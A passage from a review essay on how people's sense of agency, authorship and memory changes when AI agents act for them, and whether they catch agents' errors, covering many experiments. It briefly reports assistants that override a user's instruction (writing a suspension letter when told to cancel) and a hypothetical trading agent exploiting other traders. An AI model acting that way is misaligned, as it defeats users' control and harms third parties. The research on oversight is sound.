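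Participants underestimated the gap between the key press and the beep, were about right on the gap between the beep and the voice, and overestimated the gap between the voice and the movement. Choosing the direction themselves made no difference. Didion and colleagues saw two weaknesses in this experiment. The beep separated the command from the computer's response, and participants had no reason to care where the square went.

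They corrected both in a second experiment, with data from 47 people. Participants now moved a ghost-like character left or right to win or lose ten points, and the key press directly triggered the computer's voice. When participants could choose the direction, they chose the winning one more than 99 per cent of the time, so they evidently understood the aim. They estimated the gaps and also rated, from 0 to 4, how much they felt they had caused the character to move.

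Participants' estimates of the gap between the key press and the voice were about 42 milliseconds lower than its length alone would predict, which is evidence of binding for the computer's response. Their estimates of the gap between the voice and the character's movement were about 31 milliseconds too high, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .059). Binding would have made them too low. Again, choosing the direction had no significant effect on the estimates, but it clearly affected the ratings. Participants mostly said that they had caused the movement after pressing an arrow, but after pressing the space bar they mostly said that they had not, whether they had won or lost points.

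Those low ratings were accurate, because the space bar made the character move but chance decided where it went. The experiment therefore shows that people can tell when they have influenced an outcome. It does not show that a vague instruction leads people to disown a result they helped produce. Most delegation falls somewhere between the two conditions. Ruth's instruction to handle scheduling emails left the date open, but the agent looked for one that suited her calendar instead of picking at random. None of Didion's participants gave a vague instruction to a computer that then tried to do what they would have wanted.

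The lack of binding for the final outcome is harder to interpret. In the flight simulator, the interval began with the participant's own button press, except under full automation. In this experiment, as with the leaders and followers, the last interval ran from someone else's action to its effect. To test whether people bind an outcome to their instruction, researchers would have to ask about the whole interval from the key press to the movement.

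Didion and colleagues used a regression to remove the effect of each gap's length, which leaves errors that average roughly zero across all the gaps. The results of −42 and +31 milliseconds therefore show that participants compressed the first gap relative to the second. They are weaker evidence that participants did not compress the second gap at all, although Didion and colleagues report that the uncorrected errors in their first experiment showed a similar pattern.

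Didion and colleagues conclude that designers who want users to take responsibility cannot rely on an instinctive feeling of agency and should encourage deliberate reflection. They also write that they would need further evidence to prove that their results apply to personal agents. The finding about ratings seems more likely to apply than the other, because it requires only that people know what they chose.

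### A partner who might step in

Ratings and binding fell together in the flight simulator, but *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, by Le, Burke and Bayliss, found that they can move in opposite directions. This suggests that machines do not simply erode people's sense of agency. Participants watched a growing circle and pressed a key to stop it before it turned red. The longer they waited, the fewer points they lost, but if it turned red they lost the most. In some blocks they worked alone, and in others an artificial partner called Bobby, shown as a smiling face on the screen, could also stop the circle. Bobby was a simple program set to respond on 30 per cent of trials.

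In the first experiment, with 123 people analysed, participants rated their control at 68.7 out of 100 when alone and 63.5 with Bobby. Yet binding was stronger with Bobby, as participants reproduced the interval between their action and its effect at 98 per cent of its true length when alone and 91 per cent when Bobby could also act. A second experiment, with 102 people, found the same pattern. Ratings fell from 71.6 to 62.0, and the reproduced interval shrank from 89 to 84 per cent. When Bobby could only watch, neither measure differed significantly from working alone.

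Le and colleagues analysed binding only on trials where the participant stopped the circle, so their results concern how people feel about their own actions when a machine could have acted instead. Ruth might feel slightly less in control of an email she types herself if she knows her agent could have written it.

Le and colleagues think the ratings fell because responsibility seemed shared, and because wondering what Bobby would do made it harder to decide whether to act. They suggest two reasons why binding rose. Participants could have left the job to Bobby, so pressing the key was more of a choice, and earlier research has linked having more options to stronger binding. The brain may also distinguish a person's own actions more sharply when someone else could have produced the same result.

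The fall in ratings is better established than the rise in binding. The rise only just reached statistical significance when the researchers combined both experiments, and binding did not differ significantly between when Bobby could act and when Bobby only watched. Even so, the results are hard to explain as the feeling of agency simply eroding. Binding gave no sign of a weaker feeling of agency, and the ratings fell even though participants could stop the circle as freely as before.

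Vantrepotte and colleagues report another result we would not expect if the feeling eroded. Their participants, 34 in the final analysis, judged which way a cloud of dots was drifting and pressed an arrow key to avoid it. On some trials they chose the key themselves, and on others the computer chose it for them. A sound followed the keypress, and they estimated the delay between the two. Binding was strongest with the least reliable computer, where participants underestimated the delay by 159 milliseconds on average, compared with 127 with the most reliable. Reliability had this effect only when the computer displayed a confidence level. When no confidence level was displayed, binding was stronger when the computer chose the key than when participants did.

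Vantrepotte and colleagues suggest that people put more effort into a task when their assistant is unreliable, and that binding reflects this effort. Participants rated the reliable computer as more useful and more satisfying, so their stronger binding with the unreliable one did not mean they preferred it. If this explanation is correct, a good agent could weaken binding because its users, with some justification, put in less effort. The researchers did not ask participants how much control they felt, so we can't tell from their results whether reported control would have changed in the same direction as binding or in the opposite one.

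Binding may be a poor measure of agency when the partner is a machine. In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) had people press virtual buttons alone, with a computer and with another person. Motorised handles let each participant feel their partner's pull on a shared cursor. Binding was about equally strong in all three conditions. People who reported more agency also showed more binding when paired with another person, but not when paired with the computer. Woolford and Suzuki think that binding mainly reflects how well people can predict a movement and its effects.

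### From seconds to hours

| Experiment | What the machine did | Longest interval judged | Binding | Reported control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berberian and colleagues | Chose, set and engaged a heading | 2.25 seconds | Weaker with more automation | Lower with more automation |
| Coyle and colleagues | Pulled the pointer to a target | 0.7 seconds | Weaker from medium help upwards | Not rated |
| Didion and colleagues, second experiment | Announced a direction and moved a character | 0.7 seconds | For the announcement only | High only when the person chose the direction |
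| Le and colleagues, second experiment | Could stop the circle first | 1.25 seconds | Stronger with the partner | Lower with the partner |
| Vantrepotte and colleagues | Chose which key to press | 1.25 seconds | Strongest with the least reliable system | Not rated |

AI agents now work for minutes or hours on a single instruction, whereas none of the machines in the table used a language model or took more than a few seconds to produce its result. Researchers cannot measure binding over hours, because people's estimates of such long periods are far too rough to reveal a shift of 40 milliseconds. The thresholds do not transfer either. Coyle's medium setting is specific to one pointer algorithm, and there is no obvious way to tell whether an agent that drafts an email and picks the date has automated 60 or 95 per cent of the task.

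The machines also had few choices. Participants knew that the character would go left or right and that the aircraft would turn. Ruth's agent reads a thread, picks a date and makes a promise about a trainer, and she could not have listed the possible results in advance. Research on this kind of mental work is scarce. In *Whose mind is it anyway?*, Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025) screened 434 papers from 2003 to 2023, found only 27 that examined agency in technology meant to support thinking, memory or decisions, and noted a lack of objective measures. In data from 27 people playing a card game, they found that brain activity differed when players believed an AI was helping them. They propose using such signals to measure agency, but the driving review warns that many other mental processes can affect them.

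Laboratory sessions last an hour or two, which is too short to show how people adapt. One study in the driving review suggests that people's sense of agency depends on what they are used to. People who learned a skill alone felt no less agency when they later shared control with a partner, but those who began with a partner felt much more agency once they worked alone, although they performed no better. Someone who has answered their own email for twenty years may therefore respond to an agent differently from someone who has always had one.

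The results for reported control are easier to apply to agents, because people can say whether they caused something no matter how long it took to happen. In the flight simulator and in Didion's game, participants reported more control over the outcome when they had made the choice that led to it. Ruth would probably be more willing to call the reply hers if she had told the agent to offer the 14th than if she had told it to keep things moving. But Didion's participants gave their ratings during the game, when they knew which key they had pressed. Someone may ask Ruth about the email a week later, when she no longer remembers what she told the agent to do.

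## What people claim and remember as their own after using AI

If someone asks Ruth a week later who wrote the email to Daniel, her answer will depend on whether she remembers that her agent had a part in it and whether she is willing to credit it. Experiments with writing, brainstorming and programming suggest that people sometimes don't mention the AI, either because they forget its part or because they are unwilling to credit it. In most of these experiments, people asked for the AI's help and saw what it produced, so the results apply better to a user who approves a draft than to one whose agent replies while she is in a meeting.

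Several of the experiments measured psychological ownership, the feeling that a thing is "mine". It can differ from claimed authorship, because people can put their names on work that doesn't feel like theirs.

### Signing an AI's postcard

Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, first described this mismatch for text written with AI. In July 2022 they asked 30 people to imagine a visit to New York and publish four postcards on a blog-style website. Participants wrote one postcard themselves, and the language model GPT-3 wrote the other three. Of these, participants could change up to 30 words of one, chose another from three versions, and accepted the last unchanged. They also marked who each text should belong to on a scale from "me" to "AI".

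Participants tended to say that all three AI postcards should belong to the AI, and being able to edit or choose made no significant difference. But when they filled in the website's author field, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI for each postcard. Draxler and colleagues call this gap the AI ghostwriter effect. Some participants explained that the AI was only a tool. One thought disclosure unnecessary as long as the person reviews the text before sending it, which Ruth did not do.

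The blank author field seems to have made a large difference. In December 2022, 96 other people each published two postcards, and the researchers told them that an AI had written one and a person called Sasha the other. This time participants chose the author from a menu that included the AI. Of the 96, 71 credited the AI and 79 credited Sasha. Draxler and colleagues report that this difference is highly significant, but their test statistic is too large for counts only eight apart.

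So the claim that people don't name the AI holds mainly for the first study, where they had to think of doing so themselves. The second study supports only the weaker claim that how far people thought the text should belong to them was a poor guide to whether they named the AI (rank correlation 0.24). Email is more like the first study, because Ruth's name appears on everything the agent sends from her account and she would have to take an extra step to add the AI's.

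*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) describes work by Wasi and colleagues in which people felt less ownership of creative content, such as poems, than of technical content, such as emails. Some were willing to claim authorship of content they did not feel they owned. Other work links ownership to how much people put into their prompts and how much control they feel, which matters for interface design. All of this assumes that people know what the AI did, but they often no longer know after a week.

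### Forgetting whose idea it was

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested source memory, the memory of where an idea or text came from. They registered their plan in advance and analysed data from 184 people. Each participant gave five ideas, each a few words long, for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. For half of the problems, they took their ideas from a chatbot. They then expanded each of the 40 ideas into a sentence, again using the chatbot half of the time.

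Participants could use the AI for the idea, the sentence, both or neither. About a week later, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 that were new to them. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea on their own or with AI support, and then answered the same question about the sentence.

| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea's source | Correct about the sentence's source |
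|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Alone | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Zindulka and colleagues report the drops as changes in odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Participants who had worked alone throughout correctly identified the idea's source 92.4 per cent of the time, or odds of about 12 to 1. The odds fell by 95 per cent, to about 0.6 to 1, when only the idea came from the AI, and by 86 per cent, to about 1.8 to 1, when only the sentence came from the AI. These drops look larger than those in the table's percentages because odds change quickly when accuracy starts near 100 per cent.

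Participants could credit each idea only to themselves or to the AI, so each error shows who wrongly got the credit. When they had put the AI's idea into their own words, they claimed it as their own 62 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing at random. When the AI had written up their idea, they credited it to the AI 36 per cent of the time. They seem to have assigned the idea to whoever wrote the sentence.

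That habit would also explain why participants did fairly well when the AI had supplied both the idea and the wording. Zindulka and colleagues conclude that using AI consistently, either for every step or for none, helps memory. But participants saw only the sentences in the memory test, not the original ideas. Someone who recognised the chatbot's wording and assumed the idea was the chatbot's too would have been right without remembering anything about the idea.

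The researchers also fitted a model that separates remembering from guessing. When participants recognised an item, they remembered the source of the idea an estimated 39 per cent of the time and the source of the sentence 62 per cent of the time. When they had forgotten the source, they tended to guess that ideas were their own and that sentences were the AI's.

Participants also overestimated their own accuracy, on average by 12 per cent for ideas and 6 per cent for sentences. These percentages are relative to their actual scores, so someone who got 50 of the 60 ideas right would typically have guessed 56. For AI ideas they had written up themselves, participants were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. If Ruth says she is sure the 14th was her own suggestion, Daniel should not give her certainty much weight.

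Users are most likely to misremember whose idea something was when an assistant suggests it and they write it up, which is a common way to use one. If the assistant recommends a date and Ruth types the reply, a week later she may well remember the date as her own idea. This could also distort her trust in the assistant. She will think it more reliable than it is if she blames herself for its bad suggestions, and less reliable than it is if she takes credit for its good ones. Zindulka and colleagues did not follow people for long enough to see whether either happens.

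### How people work out a source

The usual explanation for such errors is source monitoring. According to this theory, people infer where a memory came from rather than retrieving a stored record of its source. They consider how much visual and auditory detail the memory has, where and when it seems to have happened, what they felt, and whether they remember the mental effort of producing it. If these clues are weak, they rely on how familiar the thing seems or how easily it comes to mind.

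Participants had to think about the idea to turn the chatbot's three keywords into a sentence, and a week later they could easily have mistaken their memory of that effort for a memory of coming up with the idea. People made a similar mistake long before chatbots, in an experiment by Landau and Marsh that Zindulka and colleagues cite. Participants alternated between solving word puzzles and copying material from the experimenter, and later misattributed much of it.

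In Zindulka and colleagues' study, participants who had forgotten who wrote a sentence guessed the AI more often than themselves. This gives little support to the researchers' suggestion that people may mistake AI text for their own because it is so easy to read. More than half of the participants said they used tone, grammar, length or other features of style as clues. A user whose agent imitates her style well would lose those clues.

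Ruth cannot remember an email she never saw. Zindulka and colleagues did not test an AI that makes decisions by itself, but they expect people using one to remember even less of what happened. People do seem likely to forget more often that something happened at all, because participants recognised fewer items when the AI had supplied both the idea and the sentence (88 per cent) than when they had worked alone (98 per cent). But they could find it easier to judge who wrote something. If Ruth finds a reply she doesn't remember writing, and knows that her agent sends email, the missing memory is a good clue that the agent wrote it.

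### Goals and code

Feeling little ownership may also change what people do next. In *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026), 470 US adults wrote a reflection on the past year. Some then wrote three personal goals, while the rest retyped, word for word, three goals that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflection. The AI's goals were more specific and easier to measure, and scored 4.69 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.70 for the goals people wrote themselves. But people felt less ownership of the AI's goals, at 4.2 on a 7-point scale, compared with 6.2 for goals they wrote themselves.

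Two weeks later, 332 participants answered a second survey. Of those who had written their own goals, 72.8 per cent said they had acted on at least two of them, compared with 46.6 per cent of those with AI-written goals. Chi and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of this effect went through ownership. It splits the total effect of AI authorship into an indirect part, which passes statistically through the ownership ratings, and a direct part, which does not:

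share through ownership = indirect effect / (indirect effect + direct effect)

Chi and colleagues estimate that ownership accounts for 32 per cent of the difference in action, based on an indirect effect of 0.41 through ownership and a direct effect of 0.84. This estimate is very imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the indirect effect ran from 0.02 to 0.81, so ownership could account for almost none of the difference or for well over half of it.

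Chi and colleagues measured ownership before anyone had a chance to act, and they argue that this makes the causal direction clear. The timing does rule out the possibility that acting on a goal produced the feeling of ownership, but something else could still have caused both. The researchers randomly assigned who would write the goals, but they did not control how well the goals suited people. The AI knew only what participants had put in a short reflection, and participants were less inclined to say that its goals reflected what they truly wanted (4.9 out of 7, against 6.3). If the AI tells someone who dislikes running to run ten kilometres by June, they will probably neither feel that the goal is theirs nor train for it, and their dislike of running could explain both.

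Chi and colleagues contrast goals with emails, which are finished once somebody sends them. Ruth's email is only partly finished at that point, because it promises Daniel a trainer on the 14th and somebody has to make sure the trainer turns up. If Chi and colleagues' finding extends to promises, Ruth may be less likely to follow up on one her agent made. But the researchers measured whether participants pursued a goal, not whether they noticed anything wrong with it, so the experiment is at best indirect evidence about oversight.

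Bergh and Vassar gave 55 computer science students three short programming tasks and either ChatGPT or a Google search without AI features. The ChatGPT group scored 89 per cent on the tasks, against 69 per cent for the search group, but called only 45 per cent of the code they submitted their own, against 81 per cent. The ChatGPT group also remembered less about the tasks, scoring 41 per cent against 53 on a quiz straight afterwards and 39 against 52 two days later. Just under half of the ChatGPT group could accurately recall a line of code they had submitted, compared with 85 per cent of the search group.

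The gap in memory did not widen significantly over the two days, so it probably arose while the students were working. Students with ChatGPT finished in about 16 minutes on average instead of 24, and may have remembered less simply because they spent less time with the code. Their lower ownership ratings could just be honest. The question asked how much of the answer was theirs and how much came from an AI or the internet, so a student who had ChatGPT write half the code would be right to answer "about half". Bergh and Vassar's results give no reason to think students would have remembered more if they had felt the code was theirs.

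### Defending a choice one did not make

The people in Zindulka's experiment had a week to forget, but in experiments on choice blindness, people often accept a choice they didn't make as their own within moments of choosing. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes the classic version by Johansson and colleagues, in which participants chose between two faces and the researchers secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and some gave confident, detailed reasons for a choice they had never made. When the changes were to moral and political attitudes, participants noticed more of them, but still only a third to a half.

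Wu repeated the experiment with text from AI systems. Fifty people read pairs of AI answers and picked the better one in each pair. Four times per person, the next page showed the rejected answer, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify choosing it. Participants reported only 9 per cent of these 200 swaps. One participant had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then saw the rejected answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised it as specific and accurate.

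About 40 per cent of participants showed some sign of noticing the swaps, and nine who had not reported a single one described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have thought the website had made a mistake, or that it wasn't worth mentioning. For someone supervising an agent, noticing an error and staying silent may be little better than missing it, since the error goes uncorrected either way.

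Wu's web page falsely indicated that people had chosen the answer in front of them. Ruth's sent mail is misleading in much the same way, because her name appears above each message. If Daniel asks why she preferred the 14th, she may make up a reason on the spot, such as the room being free, and believe it. This would be a more elaborate version of what happens when people accept responsibility for typing errors that someone else inserted.

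In other respects, Wu's study fits Ruth's case poorly. Its participants were comparing unfamiliar answers to questions that had nothing to do with them, so they probably had weak preferences. The higher detection rates for moral and political attitudes suggest that people are harder to fool about things they care about. Wu's participants had also just made a choice, which primed them to defend one, whereas Ruth never chose a date. And they had no reason to distrust the page, while Ruth knows that an agent writes some of her emails.

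*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) comes closer to delegation. It studies assistants that put what they have learned about a user's past ahead of what the user now asks for. In an experiment with 360 people, the instruction was to cancel something, but in one version the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended it. In that version, 75 per cent of people sent the letter. Eleven of those who sent it still gave cancellation as their final intention, so the letter did not do what they wanted.

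The others who sent the letter are harder to interpret. They may have adopted the assistant's choice without realising it, much as people do in choice-blindness experiments. Or they may have read the letter, thought suspension was the better idea and sent it deliberately, which would be a good use of an assistant. The letter would be the same either way, so the 11 are clearer evidence of failed oversight. When the assistant openly resisted the instruction, fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent followed the instruction.

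Such a substitution can also happen without an experimenter. Yang also gave six AI models histories of earlier conversations followed by a conflicting instruction. Some models resisted the instruction, and others changed the content of their output.

### An agent that feels like oneself

Most researchers who worry about delegation think it distances people from what happens in their name. A user who delegates may not know exactly what the agent does, never meets the people it affects, and can plausibly deny having wanted the result. On this view, Ruth supervises her agent poorly because its emails do not feel like hers.

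An anonymous theoretical draft, *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, proposes that a highly personalised agent could have the opposite effect. It defines proxy agency as a state in which an AI system does what people intend so reliably that they attribute its actions to their own extended will and no longer feel they are acting through a separate assistant. The draft compares this to typing, which feels like expressing a thought rather than giving orders to one's fingers.

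The draft's main example is an investor whose agent has learned from three years of her transactions. Its trades look like ones she would make, so she approves its strategies and never overrides them. Under competitive pressure, the agent starts to exploit less informed traders. She can see these trades, but they don't seem foreign to her, so she has no prompt to ask whether they are wrong. The argument is that people examine their actions more closely when something seems to clash with what they want or value, and a familiar-looking action is less likely to seem that way. A stop button would not help the investor, because she sees no reason to use it.

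The proposed mechanism extends the finding that easy choices feel more like one's own. Accepting an agent's suggestion is easy when it fits what the user already had in mind, and the draft predicts that this ease will keep the user's sense of agency high even though the agent did most of the work. This prediction extrapolates far beyond the experiments with hidden arrows, in which people pressed the keys themselves.

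The first of the draft's three predictions is that users' sense of agency will fall steadily as a generic agent takes over more of a task, but will rise or hold level before falling if the agent is personalised. The predicted peak is at the stage where the agent suggests or drafts an action and the user can still refuse it. The prediction fails if personalisation makes no difference to this pattern.

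The second prediction is that if a personalised agent gradually adopts a harmful strategy, users will go on feeling that its actions are theirs, and will start to override it only some time after the harm begins. This would be wrong if overrides rise as soon as the harm does, or if the sense of agency has already dropped by then. The third is that training the agent to avoid harm will reduce users' sense of agency less than interrupting users with warnings or blocking the agent's actions. Nobody has tested any of the three predictions, and the draft leaves the experiments to future work.

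Both accounts predict poor supervision, so evidence that users fail to stop their agents cannot decide between them.

| | Delegation creates distance | Proxy agency |
|---|---|---|
| Felt authorship of the agent's action | Low | High |
| Why the user doesn't step in | It seems to be someone else's doing | It seems to be what the user would have done |
| What Ruth might say about the email | "The AI did that" | "That's what I'd have written" |
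| Where the risk should be greatest | Opaque agents, far from the people they affect | Agents that closely match the user |

To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure felt authorship and overrides in the same people, with agents that do equal harm. Otherwise, users might override a personalised agent less often because it makes fewer mistakes, in which case they could be trusting it to the right degree.

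The evidence on personalisation doesn't favour proxy agency. In the first study by Draxler and colleagues, half the participants received postcards written by a version of GPT-3 trained on their own writing. The others received generic postcards but were told these were personalised too. The first group's postcards matched their style better, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they felt the texts should belong to them. Chi's participants felt little authorship of goals that an AI had derived from their own reflections and written in the first person.

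Neither study is a strong test of the hypothesis. Draxler and colleagues trained their model on about two dozen short texts per person, and Chi and colleagues gave theirs a single reflection, which is far less than an agent could learn from years of someone's email. Participants in both studies also knew they were looking at an AI's work, and answered questions about ownership in the same session. The people in Zindulka's experiment who later claimed the chatbot's ideas as their own fit the hypothesis better, but they did so because they had forgotten the source, whereas under proxy agency the investor knows that an agent made the trades.

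The draft is also about harm to other people, and concedes that users should notice harm that is vivid or plainly forbidden, whereas Ruth's agent made an ordinary factual mistake. Proxy agency might still help to hide the mistake, because little would stand out to Ruth in a reply that is written in her style and gives Daniel the answer she would have liked to give. But even a reader with no feeling of authorship could miss it, since only someone who remembers what the trainer said would notice it.

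## Whether people notice errors in work they delegated

Ruth would have had to open the agent's reply, doubt one sentence in it and check a different thread to catch the mistake about the trainer, and nothing prompted her to do so. The mistake was a silent defect, an error that no failed test or warning reveals. Coding agents also produce silent defects, and these are easier to study because researchers can plant one in a program and see whether anyone finds it.

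### Defects that pass the checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The tasks included adding up members' charges and merging overlapping class times. Participants could read and edit the agent's code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. Before submitting each task, they had to pass automatic checks, which the researchers told them tested only basic functionality.

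The researchers decided in advance how good the agent's first attempt at each of the six tasks would be. In two tasks the code was correct. In two it failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two it passed the checks but contained a silent defect. Participants did one task of each kind, saw how their solutions had actually performed, and then did the other three.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a recorded outcome (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix it (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence in the first round was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.30) than when they had not (4.12). Seeing their first-round results did not make them noticeably less confident in the second round.

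The 39 per cent depended heavily on the defect, so it is not a general rate at which people catch an agent's errors. Nine of 12 people fixed the defect in the billing task, but only one of 12 fixed the defect in the class timetable task, where the code treated back-to-back classes as overlapping. Average confidence on the timetable task was still 4.08.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. But they gave these ratings at the end of each task, so finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough.

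In a larger experiment, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) found a similar mismatch between confidence and accuracy. 86 Python programmers judged AI-generated assertions, which are statements about what a piece of code should do. Their accuracy was 74 per cent on correct assertions and 49 per cent on incorrect ones, but they were about equally confident in both cases. Explanations in plain English gave no overall benefit.

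### Checking the wrong thing

Most people who missed a silent defect had checked something. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the required checks, but what they did often could not have exposed the error. In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

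Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each participant got. Their counts account for all 43 misses:

| How far the participant got | Misses |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement, but not the one the code broke | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
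| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Participants tested a specific requirement in 40 tasks, and in 35 of these they produced evidence of the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 tasks and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects without a targeted test.

More than two thirds of the misses therefore happened before anyone had tested a particular requirement. Ruth could make the same mistake with her email. If she had opened the reply, she might have checked its tone, confirmed that the 14th was free in her calendar, and felt she had looked it over properly. She would have caught the error only if she had separately looked for evidence that the trainer could make it.

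Some participants asked the agent to check the work. One pasted in the instructions and told it to handle edge cases, and another had it write tests and then ran them. This can work, but the person still has to know what the tests cover. Another participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, although the instructions said capitalization should not matter. When this participant tried mixing them, the code failed.

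Participants fixed 18 of 35 silent defects in the second round, compared with 10 of 36 in the first. The share who checked was about 91 per cent in both rounds, but recognition of the defect rose from 31 to 54 per cent of tasks. Participants may have learned from seeing their first-round results, or they may have got used to the tasks. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because everyone saw their results.

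Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself, so the difference does not show that five more minutes of checking would have caught the missed defects. Participants also spent 62 per cent of their time not typing when they fixed the defect, compared with 43 per cent when they missed it. Someone who isn't typing may be reading the code, so an employer who judged oversight by keystrokes could mistake checking for inattention.

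### After a visible failure

Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task with a visible failure, and in 1 of 11 cases when one correct task came in between. A failure may make people check more carefully, and a single success may be enough to undo this.

Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive, because only six people had a correct task in between. Another reason for caution is that participants fixed only about 39 per cent of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If one success had merely returned people to their usual level of care, they should have fixed about four of the 11 defects, but they fixed one. For that shortfall to be a real effect, a warning followed by a success would have to make people less likely to fix a defect than no warning at all. That is possible, but with six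 people the low figure could easily be partly chance.

Interviews the researchers held beforehand with 12 regular users of AI give some support to the idea that failures make people more attentive. One had caught an AI citing an article that did not exist, and said that the failure "snapped me out of it". Silent defects give no such warning. Ruth would learn of hers when the trainer complained, too late for the email to Daniel but perhaps in time for the next one.

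### Authorship and understanding

In these interviews and in others after the experiment, people linked how they checked the work to not having done it themselves. One interviewee worried that letting something act on our behalf could be bad for "being responsible for our actions". A participant in the experiment understood what the code should produce but not how all of it worked, and accepted it once the tests passed. Another accepted code because writing it alone would have taken too long.

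Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that users remain responsible for code they neither wrote nor followed closely, and that delegating may leave them without the understanding they need to evaluate it. In this account, losing that understanding weakens oversight, and whether the code feels like theirs may not matter. The researchers report no ratings of felt authorship, so their data cannot show whether people who felt more like the author found more defects. Every participant also used the agent for every task, so there was no group that wrote its own code, and the experiment cannot show that delegating made anyone worse at finding errors.

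Understanding could affect both authorship and oversight. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), a study of mostly heavy AI users, found that people who did not understand a piece of work did not feel that it was theirs. It cites a related finding by Seo and colleagues that such people also felt little responsibility for maintaining and defending the work. If Ruth cannot follow a spreadsheet that her agent built, she probably won't feel that she made it or notice a wrong formula. Making her feel more like its author would not help her understand the formula.

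*Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* also reports that people could feel strong ownership of work they lacked the skills to do without AI, so a person can feel like an author and still be unable to check the work. Encountering and rejecting bad AI output helped some people define the work as their own. For them, checking seems to have produced the sense of ownership rather than resulted from it.

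### How the brain responds to errors

The claim that a weaker sense of agency causes worse monitoring comes mainly from research on automation. Pagliari and colleagues suggest that a weaker sense of agency may help explain the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people who supervise an automated system are slow to detect its failures and take over. They cite evidence that people pay more attention to events they control and remember them better. They also cite several studies in which a reduced sense of agency coincided with weaker brain responses to the consequences of an action.

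Researchers measure these responses by recording electrical activity at the scalp. When people press the wrong key in a fast task, a negative voltage called the error-related negativity peaks about 80 milliseconds later. The review *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) describes this signal and a later one, the feedback-related negativity, which appears about 250 milliseconds after people learn that a result is worse than expected. According to one theory of the earlier signal, the brain compares a copy of the motor command with the response the person intended, much as in the comparator model of agency. This would explain why people in an early experiment could correct their own slips without being told about them.

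If Ruth types "41th" for "14th", she may notice the error before she looks at the screen. An agent's typing errors give her no such signal. This loss is limited, because the signal concerns slips, in which people fail to do what they meant to do. If Ruth had forgotten the trainer's message and written the reply herself, she would have typed what she intended, and no mismatch would have warned her. Doing the work oneself protects against this kind of mistake only if it brings the relevant facts to mind.

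People's brains also respond to errors they watch someone else make. In *Human or not human?*, participants supervised either a person or an automated system doing a task with arrowheads. Errors by either one produced a similar pattern of brain activity, but one later component of that activity was weaker when the system had made the error. The researchers had not clearly predicted this difference and asked for replications. The weaker signal doesn't mean that participants missed more errors.

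A more realistic experiment shows how hard such signals are to interpret. In *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2022) had 18 people watch a simulated aircraft steer around obstacles and judge whether each of its decisions was right. The researchers expected larger voltage responses to the system's errors than to its correct decisions, but found smaller ones. A slower rhythm called theta, however, was stronger after errors. The system was wrong 40 per cent of the time and participants had to judge every decision, whereas someone supervising a good agent sees few errors and can stop judging its decisions altogether.

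The most direct evidence linking sense of agency to monitoring comes from people's own actions when someone else could have acted. In *Beyond self-serving bias*, Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2017) found that participants felt less agency over bad outcomes when another potential agent was present. Their feedback-related negativity, a brain response associated with monitoring outcomes, was also reduced. Both effects occurred even though it was always obvious who had caused each outcome.

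*Losing Control in Social Situations* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up study in a brain scanner, used a game much like the one in Le's experiments with the artificial partner Bobby. The 20 participants stopped a balloon before it burst to limit how many points they lost. In some trials, they believed another player could stop it instead. Even when they stopped the balloon themselves, they rated their control about half a point lower on an 8-point scale in those trials.

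Robots seem to have a similar effect. In *Reduced Sense of Agency in Human-Robot interaction*, Ciardo, De Tommaso and colleagues found that people had a lower sense of agency when they played a balloon game alongside Cozmo, a small toy-like robot. In *ERP markers of action planning and outcome monitoring in human–robot interaction*, Hinz, Ciardo and Wykowska (2021) recorded brain activity from 27 people in a similar game. Larger losses produced a smaller feedback-related negativity when Cozmo was playing too.

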